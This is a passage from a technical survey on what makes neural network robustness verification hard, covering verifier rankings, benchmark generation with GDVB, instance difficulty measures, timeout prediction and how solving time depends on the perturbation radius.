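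A verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes, but halving the range of every coordinate once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs, which is 32 for ACAS Xu but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. With more inputs, a verifier that compares possible splits before choosing one also has more splits to compare. Bunel and colleagues tested such a verifier, BaBSB, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound. On ACAS Xu, it solved 98.40% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours. On MNIST images, BaBSB solved some of the easy properties but did much worse than the MILP solver.

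The input dimension that matters is the number of coordinates that can vary, not the number the network accepts. A VGGNet-16 instance that perturbs one pixel has very few varying coordinates, although the network takes 150,528 input values. Image generators in one competition benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Duong and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN splits inputs when there are few of them and splits neurons otherwise.

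Input splitting doesn't always work well on networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs, each consisting of two identical copies of a smaller network. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The copies' outputs cancel, so the result equals the constant and the property always holds, but a relaxation can fail to capture that the two outputs are equal.

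On these networks, the input-splitting verifiers did worst and the MILP solver did best. BaBSR, a neuron-splitting method designed for large convolutional networks, also did poorly. It scores each split as if the other neurons' bounds would stay the same, but in these networks settling one neuron also settles its twin. These networks are unusual because they have random weights and exactly duplicated neurons, but the results show that dependence between neurons can reverse a ranking of verifiers even in small networks.

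### Layer types and activation functions

A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. This limits how much a perturbation can change its input, but the layer may contain thousands of such neurons, each with little influence on the output. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting neurons in the sparsest convolutional layer often barely improved the overall bound. BaBSR therefore postpones those splits until the estimated gains elsewhere are small.

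A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each patch. Each comparison of two values adds a ReLU that can be unstable, as in the MEAP networks, even if the network has no other ReLUs. Finding the maximum of four values takes three comparisons, so each patch of four adds up to three unstable neurons.

Sigmoid and tanh cause a different problem because they are curved. Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero leaves two linear cases, but a sigmoid stays curved on both sides of any split, so smaller pieces reduce the relaxation error without removing it. Reluplex, Planet and the standard MILP encoding all require piecewise linear functions. Branch and bound can handle other functions if the verifier can bound them.

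Transformers add other nonlinearities, such as the softmax function in their attention layers. There is little direct experimental evidence on activation functions. Xu and colleagues compared ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks only with ERAN, the one tool in their study that supported all three. Their result shows that the choice of activation function can affect how many instances a verifier decides, but it doesn't support a general ranking.

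### Generating a benchmark from one network

Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. For example, a verifier might handle many layers or many neurons but fail when a network has both. To cover combinations of factors, Xu and colleagues built GDVB, a tool that turns one verification problem into a benchmark of varied problems.

1. The user supplies a seed, which is a network together with a property. The seed should be hard for current verifiers, since the tool mostly scales it down.
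2. The user chooses the factors and their levels. The published version varies seven factors directly: the number of neurons, fully connected layers and convolutional layers, the input dimension, the range of each input, the radius, and the centre of the ball. Most have levels of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the seed's value. The two layer counts can also be zero, and the centre moves between five images.
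3. The user rules out impossible combinations, such as a network with neither kind of layer.
4. GDVB computes a covering array, a list of combinations in which every permitted pair of levels occurs at least once.
5. For each combination, it removes or shrinks layers of the seed and adjusts the property. It then trains the new network by distillation, in which the smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of the original.
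6. It repeats the training from several random starting points, because the learned weights also affect verification.

GDVB omits the activation function from the nine factors because most of the verifiers supported only ReLU. It covers layer type through the two layer counts and varies the weights only indirectly, by retraining.

The covering array keeps the benchmark small. Suppose that there are only three factors (neurons, convolutional layers and fully connected layers), each at 100% or 50%. There are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover every pair:

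| Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. The levels above give 112,500 combinations of all seven factors before exclusions. For one of their seeds, Xu and colleagues covered every permitted pair with 44 problems. Such a benchmark can still miss an effect that occurs only when three particular levels are combined, although GDVB can also build larger arrays that cover every triple.

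### How rankings depend on the factors

Xu and colleagues applied GDVB to two seeds, a convolutional MNIST network with 48,074 neurons and DAVE-2, an 82,669-neuron network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They trained every network five times and gave each of nine verifiers four hours per problem. The table lists the average number of problems each verifier decided.

| Verifier | MNIST seed (30 problems) | DAVE-2 seed (44 problems) |
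|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN (DeepPoly) | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| ERAN (RefinePoly) | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| ERAN (DeepZono) | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| ERAN (RefineZono) | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Reluplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| BaBSB | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BaBSB, which had beaten every other method on ACAS Xu, decided none of these problems. Planet did better than Reluplex on problems from the MNIST seed and worse on those from DAVE-2. Xu and colleagues broke the DAVE-2 results down by factor and found that Reluplex did well on networks with several fully connected layers but poorly on large networks and those with convolutional layers. Reluplex seemed better than Planet on small fully connected networks and worse on networks with convolutional layers or more neurons.

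RefineZono and RefinePoly extend DeepZono and DeepPoly, but both were less effective than their predecessors on networks with more layers. A benchmark of shallow networks might not have revealed this. Xu and colleagues also warn that many of these verifiers would score similarly on a benchmark limited to networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons.

The finer comparisons are tentative. Planet decided an average of 3.4 DAVE-2 problems, about 17 over all five trainings, so its profile across seven factors is based on very few successes. The verifiers also date from 2020 or earlier. The finding that rankings depend on which networks a benchmark contains should outlast the particular order in the table.

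GDVB fixes its levels before any verifier runs, so most problems may turn out too easy or too hard. Its successor, *AdaGDVB*, adjusts the levels after each round of results. In the exploration phase, it generates a benchmark, runs one verifier, and raises or lowers the levels (by default, doubling or halving them) to find the region where that verifier begins to fail. A refinement phase then divides this region into finer steps.

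In one example with α,β-CROWN, *AdaGDVB* varied the number of neurons and the number of fully connected layers at three levels each. Each round of exploration tested the nine resulting networks on five images each, for a total of 45 problems, and seven rounds located the boundary. Two rounds of refinement added 900 problems. The search resembles a radius search, but it varies the network's size and can keep ε fixed. It also takes far more computation, because each new size requires training a new network. Locating the boundaries of four verifiers took more than 600 training runs and 3,400 verification runs.

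### What retraining leaves uncontrolled

Distillation aims to keep the new network's test accuracy close to the seed network's, but the two can still behave differently around any particular image. A network with half as many neurons also has different weights, and therefore different margins, bounds and critical radii. If it takes less time to verify, the reason may be its smaller size or a larger margin at the chosen image.

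In the experiment on learned weights, the number of properties that Planet decided varied between ten trainings of the same network, so retraining alone can affect verification difficulty. Averaging over several trainings, as GDVB does, reduces this random variation but can't remove a systematic difference, for example if smaller networks consistently have smaller margins.

Retraining can also change the correct answer, which must then be established again. Li and Nguyen object that benchmarks made by retraining or distillation take a lot of computation to produce and often have unknown answers. For the GDVB benchmark in the VeriStable study, Duong and colleagues generated 38 networks from an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and paired each with 16 properties, giving 608 problems. They removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within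 200 seconds, which left 90. Verifiers eventually proved 51 of these robust, but nobody found an answer for the other 39.

Duong and colleagues left those 39 problems out of their comparison. On the remaining 51, VeriStable solved 48, α,β-CROWN 40, MN-BaB 20 and NeuralSAT 4. These scores cover only hard problems that at least one tool could solve. A wrong "robust" answer on one of the other 39 would also have been hard to catch, because those problems had no known answer. ReluSplitter avoids this because it keeps the original answer.

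### Certified training and the meaning of ε

Training can change the difficulty of verification even when the architecture stays the same. Ordinary training reduces the error at the training inputs, while certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst error within a ball around each input. In the simplest version, the bound comes from interval arithmetic, so the network learns weights that keep its interval bounds tight. One competition benchmark, from the developers of the verifier CORA, combines a single ReLU architecture with three data sets and three training methods, two of which aim to make later verification easier.

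The 2026 competition report also gives timeout rates for six networks produced by certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. On the CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 2/255, 6.58% of instances timed out, and widening the network raised the rate to 14.33%. On both networks trained for ε = 8/255, the rate was about 1.3%, even though the radius was four times as large.

In the first comparison, the wider network produced more than twice the share of timeouts with the same data set and radius, which matches the usual effect of size. The second comparison shows that a larger ε doesn't necessarily mean a harder instance when the network changes too. Enlarging the ball for a fixed network can only add unstable neurons and lower the minimum margin, but a network trained for a larger radius has different weights, which can more than offset the effect of the larger ball.

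A perturbation of radius ε can move a first-layer neuron's input by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. For illustration, if that sum is 40, a radius of 2/255 can move the input by up to 0.31. If training for a radius of 8/255 has reduced the sum to 8, that larger radius can move the input by only 0.25. If both neurons have the same input value at the centre of the ball, the second is more likely to remain stable, even though its ball is larger. The same trade-off between radius and weight sum applies to every first-layer neuron.

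A low timeout rate doesn't show that a network is robust, because an instance avoids a timeout whether the verifier quickly proves it or an attack quickly finds a counterexample. Training for a larger radius may leave fewer images that are hard to decide either way. The timeout rates alone can't separate these explanations, because the networks for 2/255 and 8/255 differ in both weights and radius.

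The same point holds for two convolutional MNIST networks without a change of training method. Bunel and colleagues chose the radii for each network to obtain properties of varied difficulty. Because the larger network was more robust, they used radii from 0.14 to 0.175 on it and from 0.11 to 0.14 on the smaller one.

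## Estimating the difficulty of a single instance

Even when the network and ε are fixed, solving time varies widely from one input to the next. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on 703 images that one CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, with ε = 2/255 and a limit of 600 seconds per image. The verifier solved 619 instances and timed out on the other 84. The timeouts used 14 of the 15.2 hours of GPU time, while the solved instances averaged about 7 seconds each. Recognising those 84 in advance would therefore save most of the computation.

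*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), an early attempt to explain such differences, compares averages over many images. It links a MILP verifier's solving time to the number of ReLUs that the bounds can't prove stable and the number of wrong classes that can be ruled out early. Two of its MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, one took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, with 121 possibly unstable ReLUs and 6.6 of the nine wrong classes ruled out early. The other took 136 seconds, with 546 possibly unstable ReLUs and only 3.1 wrong classes ruled out.

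### Five measurements

Troxell and colleagues extend this idea to a difficulty profile, which consists of five measurements of a single instance. They required each measurement to capture a different source of difficulty and to be computable without access to a verifier's internals. Three of the measurements, and the numerator of a fourth, use a set S of points sampled from the ball, some uniformly and some with a bias towards its boundary.

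The first part is the smallest sampled margin,

M = min μ(x) over all x in S.

A small positive M suggests that a counterexample is close, so any verifier will need tight bounds or many splits. If M is negative, sampling has already found a counterexample.

The second part compares M with L, the lower bound on the margin that interval arithmetic gives for the whole ball. The relative gap is

G = (M − L) / (|M| + η),

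where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator estimates how much of the margin the intervals lose, and the denominator makes networks with different score scales comparable. A large gap should mainly trouble verifiers that depend on relaxations, above all those that compute one bound and never split.

The unstable fraction is

U = (number of unstable neurons) / (number of nonlinear neurons),

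with interval bounds deciding which neurons count as unstable. A neuron with a smooth activation function, such as a sigmoid, counts if its slope varies by more than a set threshold over its interval. A high U should trouble verifiers that split neurons and SAT-style tools that search over neuron states.

Many unstable neurons need not produce many different linear functions, so the fourth part estimates how many occur in the ball. Ideally, one would find the smallest number of convex pieces on which the margin stays within a set tolerance of a linear function. Troxell and colleagues estimate this from gradients instead. They compute the margin's gradient at each sample point, divide it by K, the largest gradient size in the ball, and round each coordinate to a grid of width τ. Then

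A = log(number of distinct rounded gradients).

A high value should make verification harder for partition searches, which may need a separate bound for each piece, and for reachability tools, whose description of the output set may become loose or complicated. For smooth networks with d inputs, Troxell and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the ideal count is at most a constant multiple of d log(1 + √(2βε/(Kτ))), where β is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. They don't use this bound as a measurement because estimates of β tend to be too pessimistic. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps, so β can be infinite.

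The last part is the effective gradient dimension,

D = average over S of ‖∇μ(x)‖₁² / (‖∇μ(x)‖₂² + η).

If the margin responds equally to r input coordinates and only to those, D is close to r. Verifiers that split inputs should be less effective when D is high, because halving the range of one coordinate then removes little of the variation in the margin.

The two-neuron network used earlier to compare relaxations, with its critical radius of 0.15, shows how the parts behave. Dense uniform sampling with a negligible η would give these values:

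| ε | M | G | U | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| 0.13 | 0.04 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.31 |

For a fixed network and centre, U cannot fall and M cannot rise as ε grows, apart from sampling noise. The other three parts are not guaranteed to move in one direction. In this example, G peaks near the critical radius, where its denominator is almost zero, and then falls. A larger ball can contain more linear regions, but K can also grow, which shrinks the scaled gradients and may make some of them round to the same value. How D changes depends on the gradients in the regions the larger ball adds.

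### What the profile explained

Troxell and colleagues computed the profile for 345 instances. They had constructed 225 of these to be robust. Another 90 came from the competition benchmark MNIST_fc, which uses fully connected networks, and 30 came from oval21, which uses convolutional networks. The constructed instances came from nine families, including MEAP, paired convolutional channels, attention layers and networks that compute polynomials. Five verifiers had 600 seconds for each constructed instance and 360 seconds for each of the others.

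| Verifier | Constructed: solved | Constructed: timeout or unknown | Constructed: error or unsupported | MNIST_fc: solved | oval21: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 32 | 0 | 41 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 23 | 12 | 35 | 18 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 25 | 40 | 47 | 8 |
| Marabou | 122 | 41 | 57 | 38 | 20 |
| nnenum | 102 | 45 | 77 | 37 | 3 |

The eight constructed runs missing from the table ended in false counterexamples. All tools ran on a server with 32 processor cores, which puts the GPU-based α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

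Troxell and colleagues used the AUC to test how well each part separates timeouts from solved instances. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved instance, so a part with no predictive value scores 0.5. Smaller margins should be harder, so a useful score for the smallest margin would be below 0.5. The researchers plot the scores over all the benchmarks together, but in the text they don't rank the five parts and focus instead on how the parts combine and on particular groups of instances.

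One such combination involves the unstable fraction U and the gradient dimension D. When D was small, the share of timeouts hardly depended on U, possibly because a verifier can settle many neurons at once by splitting the few input coordinates that matter. But the pattern may also come from the mix of instances. In one constructed family, the first layers map the whole ball to a single point, so everything after them is constant and the gradient is zero. Four of the verifiers solved all five instances of this family in under 6 seconds on average, and the fifth doesn't support them. Such instances have a small D and are easy no matter how many neurons are unstable under interval bounds.

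Another family isolates the effect of loose bounds. Each wrong class's score is a convex function of the input, so its maximum over the ball is at a corner, and a proof only has to consider the corners. These instances have A = 0 and D close to 0, but verifiers slowed down or timed out as G grew. Marabou solved 12 of the 22 instances, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved 19. Troxell and colleagues suggest testing tighter relaxations on this family and new splitting rules on MEAP.

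Troxell and colleagues also used the profile to diagnose the hardest competition instances. The last 16 instances of MNIST_fc all have a relative gap G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest of that benchmark, so they name loose interval bounds as the likely main obstacle. That is plausible, but G can also be large because M is close to zero. G measures only plain interval bounds, while most of the verifiers start with tighter relaxations.

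At most two verifiers solved each of instances 10 to 16 in oval21, and all seven instances have a gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. Troxell and colleagues conclude that these instances are hard because the margin is sensitive to many input coordinates. However, the gradient dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Part of the contrast therefore reflects image size, since no MNIST instance could have reached 1,000.

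### Measures that did not make the list

Troxell and colleagues list 22 other candidates that they tested and discarded, usually because they correlated only weakly with running time or timeouts.

| Discarded candidates | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Parameter count, layer count, number of nonlinear neurons | They mostly measure size, and a large network can be easy |
| Number of unstable neurons, absolute interval gap, raw count of activation patterns, gradient concentration | A normalised version is in the profile |
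| Mean sampled margin | One region with a low margin can make an instance hard |
| Interval lower bound on the margin | The relative gap measures looseness more directly |
| Gradient size, variation of the gradient, highest gradient dimension, local Lipschitz estimate, curvature | Noisy or dependent on the scale of the scores |
| Absolute and relative error of a linear approximation | Dependent on scale, or weakly correlated |
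| Margin relative to the drop a linear model predicts, or to a Lipschitz bound | They mix several effects or need loose estimates |
| Four combinations of two measures | Hard to interpret, with little added information |

Using the fraction of neurons that are unstable instead of their number loses information, because the number limits the size of the search. In the 2017 MILP data, a network with 48,064 ReLUs had about 312 possibly unstable ones, or 0.6%, and took 46 seconds per image to verify. Another had 400 ReLUs, of which 55, or 14%, were possibly unstable, and took 3.7 seconds. The number ranks these two networks correctly by verification time, while the fraction reverses them. Even the number isn't enough to predict the time, since a third network with 298 possibly unstable ReLUs took 312 seconds. The verifier couldn't rule out any wrong class early for that network.

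### How far to trust the estimates

Random samples can badly overestimate the smallest margin when the network has many inputs. Suppose the margin is linear in 784 pixels, with the same slope c for each. The worst perturbation lowers it by 784cε. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the change in the margin has a standard deviation of only 28cε. The lowest of a thousand such samples would typically be about 90cε below the unperturbed margin, less than an eighth of the worst drop. An attack that follows the gradient would find the worst point in one step. The error in M also carries over to the relative gap.

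The pooled scores are correlations over a deliberately mixed set of instances. Different families have different architectures, sizes and margins, so a measurement can separate timeouts from solved instances just by identifying the family. Troxell and colleagues don't fit a predictor on some instances and test it on others. To limit computation, they repeated the verifier runs with only a few random seeds, so an instance near the time limit could have ended differently. They don't claim that the profile captures everything that determines running time.

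Changing one factor at a time gives stronger evidence, as when Li and Nguyen made neurons unstable without changing the network's function. Troxell and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on their polynomial networks, whose neurons raise their input to a power instead of applying a ReLU. They ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per setting, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. Varying the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500, caused no timeouts. Raising the power from 10 to 22 caused three timeouts, and reducing the distance between the ball and a known point on the decision boundary from 0.005 to 0.0001 caused four.

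This fits the idea that difficulty comes from a small margin, not from size alone. But moving the ball closer to the boundary also enlarged its radius from 0.015 to 0.0199, and each setting had only five instances. Successful runs averaged between 6 and 10 seconds in every setting, so the harder settings mostly caused more timeouts rather than slower proofs.

### Predicting a timeout during the run

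Kaulen and colleagues start the verifier, check its progress every 10 seconds, and stop it when a timeout looks almost certain. The features they use to predict timeouts overlap with the difficulty profile but also include information from the verifier's search.

| Source of difficulty | Difficulty profile | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a counterexample | Smallest margin among random samples | Margin at x₀ and at the best point an attack finds |
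| Loose bounds | Relative gap of the interval bound | The verifier's own first bounds |
| Instability | Fraction of neurons | Number of neurons |
| Shape of the margin | Distinct gradients, effective dimension | None |
| Progress of the search | None | Branches created and proved, depth, current bounds, computing time per batch |

For each checkpoint, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 200 decision trees, to estimate the probability that the verifier won't finish within 600 seconds. The run stops if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, normally 0.99. They tested the method on 11 benchmarks with three branch-and-bound verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, though not every verifier supported every network. They trained a separate classifier for each verifier and benchmark at each checkpoint, and always tested it on instances left out of training.

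Among instances still running after 10 seconds, the classifiers recognised 84% of the timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable instances. Total running time fell by 64%. On the CIFAR-10 network with 84 timeouts, α,β-CROWN took 4.3 hours instead of 15.2 and still solved all 619 instances. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cut the time to 45 minutes but left 15 of them unsolved.

The method works less well when one outcome is rare. On a small convolutional MNIST network, α,β-CROWN had timed out on only one of 980 images, so the classifiers had almost no timeouts to learn from, and they wrongly stopped 10 solvable instances. The 64% also excludes the time needed to produce the training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on recorded runs, training each classifier on four-fifths of a benchmark's instances, which had run until they finished or reached the time limit.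 A user with a new network would have to do such runs first, so the method helps most when many more instances of the same kind remain.

The most useful features generally described the search tree, such as the number of branches. The first bounds and attack results mattered mainly at early checkpoints, but they were the most important features on two small fully connected networks where α,β-CROWN also used a MILP solver. The number of unstable neurons mattered little. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to the 600-second time limit, within which no verifier could explore the whole tree. The result is consistent with the evidence that instability slows verification, because each classifier was trained on only one network and so could not learn from the large differences in instability between networks.

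Predicting the running time proved much harder. Kaulen and colleagues made one prediction per instance, after 10 seconds. For α,β-CROWN on the two small fully connected networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 and 0.93, where 1 means a perfect ordering. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark from the developers of Marabou, it was 0.59 for α,β-CROWN and 0.15 for VeriNet. The verifiers solved most instances of that benchmark either very quickly or not at all, so there were few intermediate times to learn from. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the time predictions didn't generalise well enough to be useful.

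Other work uses differences in difficulty to choose the method for each instance. *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) studies this for MILP verifiers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a simpler scheme that starts with the method that needs the least computation and passes only the inputs it can't certify to methods that need more. The scheme can also stop early, using a threshold set from experiments. The estimated saving for one sequence of methods is 25%. The first method that certifies an input also gives a rough measure of that instance's difficulty.

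## How solving time changes with the perturbation radius

The perturbation radius ε is the easiest factor affecting solving time to change, because changing it requires neither a new network nor a new input. For a given network and correctly classified input, solving time typically rises and then falls as ε grows. At small radii, the verifier proves robustness almost immediately. Around the critical radius, it may run for hours. At much larger radii, an attack finds a counterexample within seconds.

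*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) contains an early plot of this pattern. The network turned an image into a sequence, and a counterexample was a perturbed image that made the sequence longer than the correct one. A MILP verifier had 30 minutes per image. It proved that small radii allow no counterexample, and attacks succeeded at large radii, but at radii in between, a large share of the images remained undecided.

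### Why the middle is expensive

At a small radius, most neurons are stable and the minimum margin is well above zero, so even a loose bound can be positive. In the earlier two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation proves robustness at radii up to about 78% of the critical radius without a split.

As the radius grows toward the critical radius, the minimum margin shrinks while the relaxation error tends to grow. The verifier can discard a piece of the ball only when the error on that piece is smaller than the margin there. Large pieces far from the worst point may still pass this test, but near that point the error must be close to zero. Suppose a verifier splits the input region into boxes and its error is proportional to a box's width. Each time the remaining margin halves, the boxes around the worst point must become half as wide, which takes another round of splits. Splitting neurons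 eventually removes all the error, but it can take up to 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons.

Just above the critical radius, counterexamples exist but may occupy only a tiny part of the ball. If the attack misses them, the verifier starts splitting the problem and may have to work through many pieces that contain no counterexample, much as it would for a robust instance. At larger radii, more starting points lead an attack to a counterexample, and the run ends as soon as it finds one, so the large number of unstable neurons no longer affects the solving time.

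### Slower proofs in larger balls

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, measured the rising part of the curve with ε defined instead as the number of pixels that may change, each by any amount. There are 80 million ways to choose three pixels in an MNIST image and about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six. Their verifier, FocusBranch, bounds the margin over large groups of these choices and splits any group it can't verify. For a linear function, the lowest value over the ball is the value at the centre minus the sum of the ε largest drops that single pixels can cause, so each additional pixel can lower the bound further.

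Before verification, Deng and colleagues ran an attack and set aside every image with a known counterexample. FocusBranch then had 30 minutes for each remaining image. They tested 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks at all four radii, with 1,058 correctly classified images in total. Adding up their results gives this table:

| Pixels that may change | Counterexample already known | Proved robust | Neither | Average time per proof |
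|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 | 5 s |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 32 s |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 108 s |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 222 s |

The averages understate the growth because they leave out runs that ended without a proof. The images also differ from row to row, since those with known counterexamples drop out. Growth rates varied between networks. On a small network trained to resist pixel changes, the average time rose from under 0.1 to 53.5 seconds, and FocusBranch still proved 80% of the remaining images at six pixels. On a convolutional Fashion-MNIST network, the average time rose from 17 to 602 seconds, and the share proved fell from 100% to 8.5%.

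Troxell and colleagues tested polynomial networks at radii that reach much closer to the decision boundary. Each ball's centre lies 0.02 from a known point on the boundary, so the critical radius is at most 0.02. α,β-CROWN solved all five instances when ε was 75% of that distance, four of five at 95% and one of five at 99.5%. The instances are labelled robust because a numerical search from 50 starting points found no other part of the boundary inside the ball, which is strong evidence but not proof.

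Troxell and colleagues also ran three verifiers on selected instances from the same family, with a limit of 360 seconds. On networks of degree 10 with a gap of 0.005 between the ball and the known point, α,β-CROWN took 8 to 10 seconds and NeuralSAT took 38 to 44. When the gap was between 0.002 and 0.0002, α,β-CROWN took 32 to 35 seconds, with no clear trend, and at 0.0001 it timed out. NeuralSAT timed out at every gap of 0.002 or less, and PyRAT timed out at every gap. Solving therefore becomes slow at a different radius for each verifier. The slowdown can also be abrupt, but there was only one instance at each of the smaller gaps, so some of the jumps may come from differences between instances.

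Proofs also become harder as ε grows when the property is not centred on a particular input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares a network's outputs at pairs of nearby inputs, considering only predictions above a chosen confidence. On one benchmark, the method proved the property at ε = 0.001 for every confidence threshold from 0.6 upwards. At ε = 0.01, it ran out of time or memory for thresholds of 0.8 or less. A higher threshold can offset a larger radius because it leaves fewer inputs to check.

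Some networks have no intermediate range of radii where verification is slow. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that larger radii made verification slower for networks with two-valued weights and activations. But the average solving time stayed below 0.02 seconds at every radius, and setting up each problem took more than ten times as long, so the total time changed little with the radius.

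### When counterexamples are slow to find

Solving time falls at large radii only if the verifier has a good way to find counterexamples. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose MILP solver that runs no attacks. They tested three fully connected MNIST networks on ten images, leaving out any image that a network misclassified.

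For each pair of network and image, they first tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, with a one-hour limit for each. They then searched near the critical radius in steps of 0.002. They moved up from the largest radius proved robust, and down from the smallest radius with a counterexample, until the solver timed out. Of the resulting 798 instances, the solver proved 285 robust, found counterexamples for 36, timed out on 474 and ended in errors on three.

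Many timeouts fell near the transition, as expected, but most of the instances that should have been non-robust also timed out. On the largest network, the solver found no counterexample at any radius. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this may be because no attack was used. Their results show the long solving times expected near the transition, but not the quick counterexamples expected at large radii.

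The experiment was designed mainly to test warm-starting, in which the solver reuses its search tree from a similar instance. Starting from the nearest radius with a proof let it solve 170 instances that had timed out before, and starting from the nearest radius with a counterexample let it solve another 21. But on non-robust instances it had already solved, starting from another non-robust instance raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds. So even with the same solver, the radii that cause a timeout depend on where the search starts.

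Counterexamples can also be too rare for random sampling to find. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) tested 500 properties of a collision-detection network with six inputs, and 172 of those properties had counterexamples. Random sampling missed the counterexamples to 8 of the 172, while the paper's statistical method found at least one for each, with far fewer samples. A gradient-based attack might also find such points, because it doesn't depend on hitting them by chance, but it can get stuck.

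MEAP instances have no counterexample at any radius, so the verifier must still prove robustness however large the ball becomes.

### One change of answer, but no such rule for time

Although the solving time can rise and fall, the correct answer changes at most once as ε grows. Take two radii ε₁ < ε₂ with the same network and centre. An input whose coordinates all differ from x₀ by at most ε₁ also satisfies the weaker limit ε₂, so B(x₀, ε₁) lies inside B(x₀, ε₂). Write m(ε) for the minimum of μ(x) over B(x₀, ε). The minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so

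m(ε₂) ≤ m(ε₁).

If m(ε₂) is positive, m(ε₁) must be positive too, so a property that holds at one radius holds at every smaller one. In the other direction, a counterexample in the smaller ball is also in the larger one. The critical radius is therefore the distance from x₀ to the nearest counterexample:

ε* = min ‖x − x₀‖∞ over all x with μ(x) ≤ 0.

The smallest radius at which an instance has a counterexample is ε*. The instance is robust at every radius below ε* and non-robust from ε* upwards, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. For a ReLU network, ε* exists whenever there is any counterexample, since the margin is continuous. The same argument works when ε counts changed pixels, because those balls are also nested. It doesn't apply when the network or the centre changes along with the radius.

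This ordering justifies a binary search for ε*. The search starts with a radius that the verifier has proved robust and a larger one with a counterexample, then tests the midpoint. A proof raises the lower end to the midpoint, and a counterexample lowers the upper end to it. Each query halves the interval, so searching 200 candidate radii takes at most eight queries.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also uses the nesting to save computation. When a verifier learns that no counterexample in a large ball can have a particular combination of neuron states, the same is true in every smaller ball, so later queries at smaller radii can reuse this conflict. A conflict learned in a small ball may not hold in a larger one.

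A timeout interrupts the binary search because it doesn't show which half of the interval contains the critical radius ε*. The search can try other radii, but it may end with a proof at one radius, a counterexample at a larger one, and only timeouts between them. The critical radius is still well defined, but the search has established only that it lies between those two radii.

Searching for a radius with a given solving time is less reliable even without timeouts. A larger ball can lead the verifier to choose a different first split and finish sooner, so the time need not rise steadily up to ε* or fall steadily afterwards. It makes sense to try a larger radius after a quick proof and a smaller one after a quick counterexample, but there may be no radius between the two that takes, say, a minute. The time may jump from seconds to a timeout, or stay short at every radius. A search can still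 find a hard instance in practice, but its failure doesn't prove that none exists.

### Robustness distributions

Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how much critical radii vary between images in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025). They define a network's robustness distribution as the collection of its critical radii over many correctly classified images. They studied 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Removing misclassified images left 2,301 pairs of network and image. For each pair, they searched among 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, allowing an hour of processor time per query.

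A single slow query can hold up a binary search, so k-binary search runs k queries at once. With k = 2, the queries divide the remaining range into three equal parts. If the query at the larger radius proves robustness, the network must also be robust at the smaller radius, so the search cancels the query there. If the query at the smaller radius finds a counterexample, the search cancels the query at the larger radius. When a result doesn't settle the other query, the search starts a new query in the middle of the updated range.

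The table gives the results per training image. "Elapsed time" is the time from start to finish, while "processor time" is the total time spent on all the parallel queries.

| Queries at once (k) | Average number of queries | Most queries | Average elapsed time | Average processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 74 | 2.7 h | 2.8 h |
| 2 | 11.8 | 19 | 1.9 h | 3.5 h |
| 4 | 18.3 | 31 | 1.5 h | 5.4 h |
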